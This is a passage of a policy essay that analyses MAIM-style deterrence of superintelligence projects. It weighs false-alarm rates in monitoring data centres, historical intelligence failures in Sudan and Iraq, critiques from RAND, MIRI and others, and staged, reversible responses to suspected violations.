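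The strike condition fits this case well. C was small because Sudan could do little to retaliate, and a nerve-gas attack by al-Qaeda would have been a very large loss, so a modest probability was enough to meet the condition. But the strike had little value as a deterrent, because Sudan had no chance to open the factory to inspectors beforehand and so couldn't have saved it by complying. The attack also destroyed much of what inspectors could have examined afterwards.

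The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after years of monitoring and several months of renewed inspections. They said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

Some of the mistakes resemble those a workload detector could make. The CIA thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on one informant, who had made them up. Reports that seemed to support one another had a common source, just as several detectors can give the same false alarm for the same reason.

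American leaders' reasoning also matched the strike condition. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in late 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. A government that accepts this rule would act on a single alarm in the 1,000-site example.

Iraq is a discouraging precedent for the watched state. Saddam Hussein had given up the weapons and lost power anyway, so f turned out to be very high. He had added to the suspicion by obstructing inspectors for years. The Survey Group found that he did this partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. A country could also want a rival to overestimate its AI capabilities. The American government had other aims in Iraq, so the false alarm doesn't fully explain the war.

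We can't estimate from these two cases how often false alarms lead to attacks, because they are famous because the intelligence was wrong or doubtful. Neither target had nuclear weapons, so C was much lower than it would be for an attack on the United States or China.

A more recent incident did involve two nuclear powers. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, adds that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The risk of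 a clash with China did not prevent these preparations. An alarm about a data centre could also reach commanders as a confident statement with no error rate.

### Can the watcher see enough?

Arnold's main objection to MAIM is that neither government could observe the other's progress well enough. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is pulling ahead quickly, when China is actually preparing a national cloud service. American officials carry out their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

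Arnold traces such mistakes to the limits of what spies can measure. Spies can see chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, or in one of many scattered laboratories. Spying is also provocative, because an agent monitoring a rival's AI project looks much like one stealing from it. Governments may also spread false information to appear less advanced than they are.

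Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help by giving states a reason to accept inspections. They also point to projections in which a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

The comparison with an unregulated race is fair, since frightened states might attack each other's data centres with or without a doctrine. But it doesn't make alarms more accurate. The time estimate, if it is right, is more useful, because the checks described earlier take two to four weeks.

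Inspections would help most, but *Refining MAIM* argues that the way MAIM is supposed to obtain them is circular. A state threatens to strike if its rival crosses a red line and uses that threat to demand inspections, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line. MIRI suggests that the state would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would be much broader coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with each state's own spying and develop into shared verification. In that case, alarms would be least reliable in the early years, when sabotage is the only form of enforcement.

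### Would the threat deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, a strike leaves a cheater little worse off than compliance would have.

S is then no longer the same for everyone. Suppose a cheater loses 50 from a strike but a complying state loses 100, because the strike also destroys services that the state was entitled to run. With d at 0.9 and f at 0.5, the cheater expects to lose 45 and the complying state 50. The complying state would do better by cheating even if the secret project were worth nothing.

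Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the worst attacks. If it ignored every warning and hardened its data centres, other states would have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

When alarms are often false, a state's defensive reaction to sabotage is weak evidence that it violated the agreement. An innocent state whose data centre has just been sabotaged also has good reason to harden the building and distrust foreign inspectors. Suppose 90% of violators and 60% of innocent states would react this way. If the probability of a violation was 3% before the reaction, it would rise only to 4.4% afterward.

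Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates and extends the RAND critique. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, so no single moment would clearly justify an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

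Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But a government loses nothing by staying well clear of attacking a power grid, whereas its economy depends on running large data centres. A vague rule about data centres therefore exposes lawful behaviour to attack.

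### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack, can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons survive, and its retaliation is very likely to succeed. The weapons don't act on their own, and both sides understand all of this. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of these: an obvious red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They consider the other three uncertain.

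Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong test. MAIM is meant to stop a project before it is complete, so it doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or on knowing who carried out an attack. This removes some of the seven conditions but not the red line or visibility, the two that determine how often a state would strike by mistake.

Attribution also matters more when the target is innocent. The leaders of a state that is secretly training a dangerous model can guess why its chips failed. If the state is only serving chatbot users, its leaders have no violation to stop, and they may suspect a manufacturing fault or the first attack in a war.

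Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would dare carry out the threat. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that it would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Such caution would reduce the number of mistaken strikes, but it would also mean that the threat behind MAIM was partly a bluff.

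In a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates a 25% chance that this dynamic will slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will then sabotage American AI enough to cause that delay, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. None of the three covers sabotage of a project that wasn't dangerous, so the estimate is little use for judging the harm done by false alarms.

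### Stronger evidence for stronger action

The strike condition compares attacking only with doing nothing. Milder options weaken the case for an attack, because its extra benefit over the next mildest response must outweigh its extra harm. The table gives an invented example.

| Response | Cost to the watcher | Loss averted if the violation is real | Probability at which it beats the milder options |
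|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed suspension of the suspect job | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Covert slowdown of the run | 20 | 300 | 10% |
| Cyberattack that destroys chips | 120 | 600 | 33% |
| Missile strike | 390 | 900 | 90% |

If a missile strike were the only option, the watcher should use it when a violation is more than 43% likely. If milder options are also available, the threshold for a missile strike rises to 90%. After one alarm, a violation is 3% likely, which would justify a suspension. If two independent tests both indicate a violation, the probability is 51%, which would justify a cyberattack but not a missile strike.

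A response in stages can also improve compliance. Suppose the watcher still has a false-alarm rate of 50%, but an alarm leads only to a suspension that costs the watched state 5. A strike costing 100 follows only if an inspection confirms the violation, which happens to 80% of cheaters and 0.1% of complying states. A cheater then expects to lose 84.5 and a complying state 2.6. This deters cheating that would gain the state up to about 82, compared with 40 if the watcher strikes straight after the alarm. The limit is higher because a false alarm now usually costs a complying state only the suspension.

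If enforcement is to tolerate false alarms, its early steps have to be reversible. A suspended job can resume, and a developer whose training run has been tampered with can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Destroyed chips may take months to replace, and deaths are permanent. But a violator also recovers from reversible steps. *Refining MAIM* reports that sabotage had not yet halted AI development in any of the tabletop exercises its author had joined, in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. A government that finds the early steps ineffective will be tempted to escalate, even though the failure of an attack is no evidence that the target is guilty.

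An agreed suspension, requested openly, is a safer first step than covert sabotage, as well as easier to reverse. It gives an innocent operator a chance to explain what its chips were doing, which secret tampering doesn't. An operator that discovers malware also can't tell whether the intruder planned to slow one job or disable the whole site.

A staged response is fast enough for a month-long run on 1,000 chips. If a site is large enough to finish the same run within hours, only a suspension agreed in advance, perhaps one that takes effect automatically, would come soon enough.

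### Where data centres stand and what they do

Delaney's policies for those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence include putting data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure. An attack on such a site would kill fewer people and might look less like the start of a war.

Separating training from inference would reduce mistakes as well as deaths. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that 900 of the 1,000 sites in the earlier example have links too slow for prohibited training to be practical. The one violator must then be among the other 100 sites. A single alarm at one of those is right about 25% of the time, up from 3%, and a round of checks flags about three innocent sites instead of 31. If the watcher struck one of these 100 sites by mistake, most consumer services would keep running elsewhere.

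But making a strike less harmful also makes it more tempting. If remote siting reduces C from 20 to 5 while L stays at 100, the watcher needs only a 5% probability of a violation to justify a strike, instead of 20%. A state that agreed to put its data centres in the desert could therefore make its rival more willing to attack them. It could reasonably ask for a stricter standard of proof in return.

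MIRI would move the red line to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Lawful inference then couldn't cause a false alarm, just as it can't under the MIRI draft's limit on unregistered chips. But the rule would also forbid many otherwise lawful uses of those chips, and countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

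Mazarr would drop the threat of attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, which they think would deter conflict without interrupting American progress. In the strike condition, resilience reduces L, the loss from a rival's lead. If it cut that loss from 100 times the cost of a strike to ten times, the probability required to justify a strike would rise from 1% to 10%, and a single alarm would no longer be enough.

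Mazarr's version of resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. Hardening buildings would make a rival's strike less likely to succeed, but hiding them would make it harder for inspectors to clear an innocent state. A government can avoid this conflict with protective measures that don't involve hiding chips, such as disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks and strengthening the defences of its power grid.
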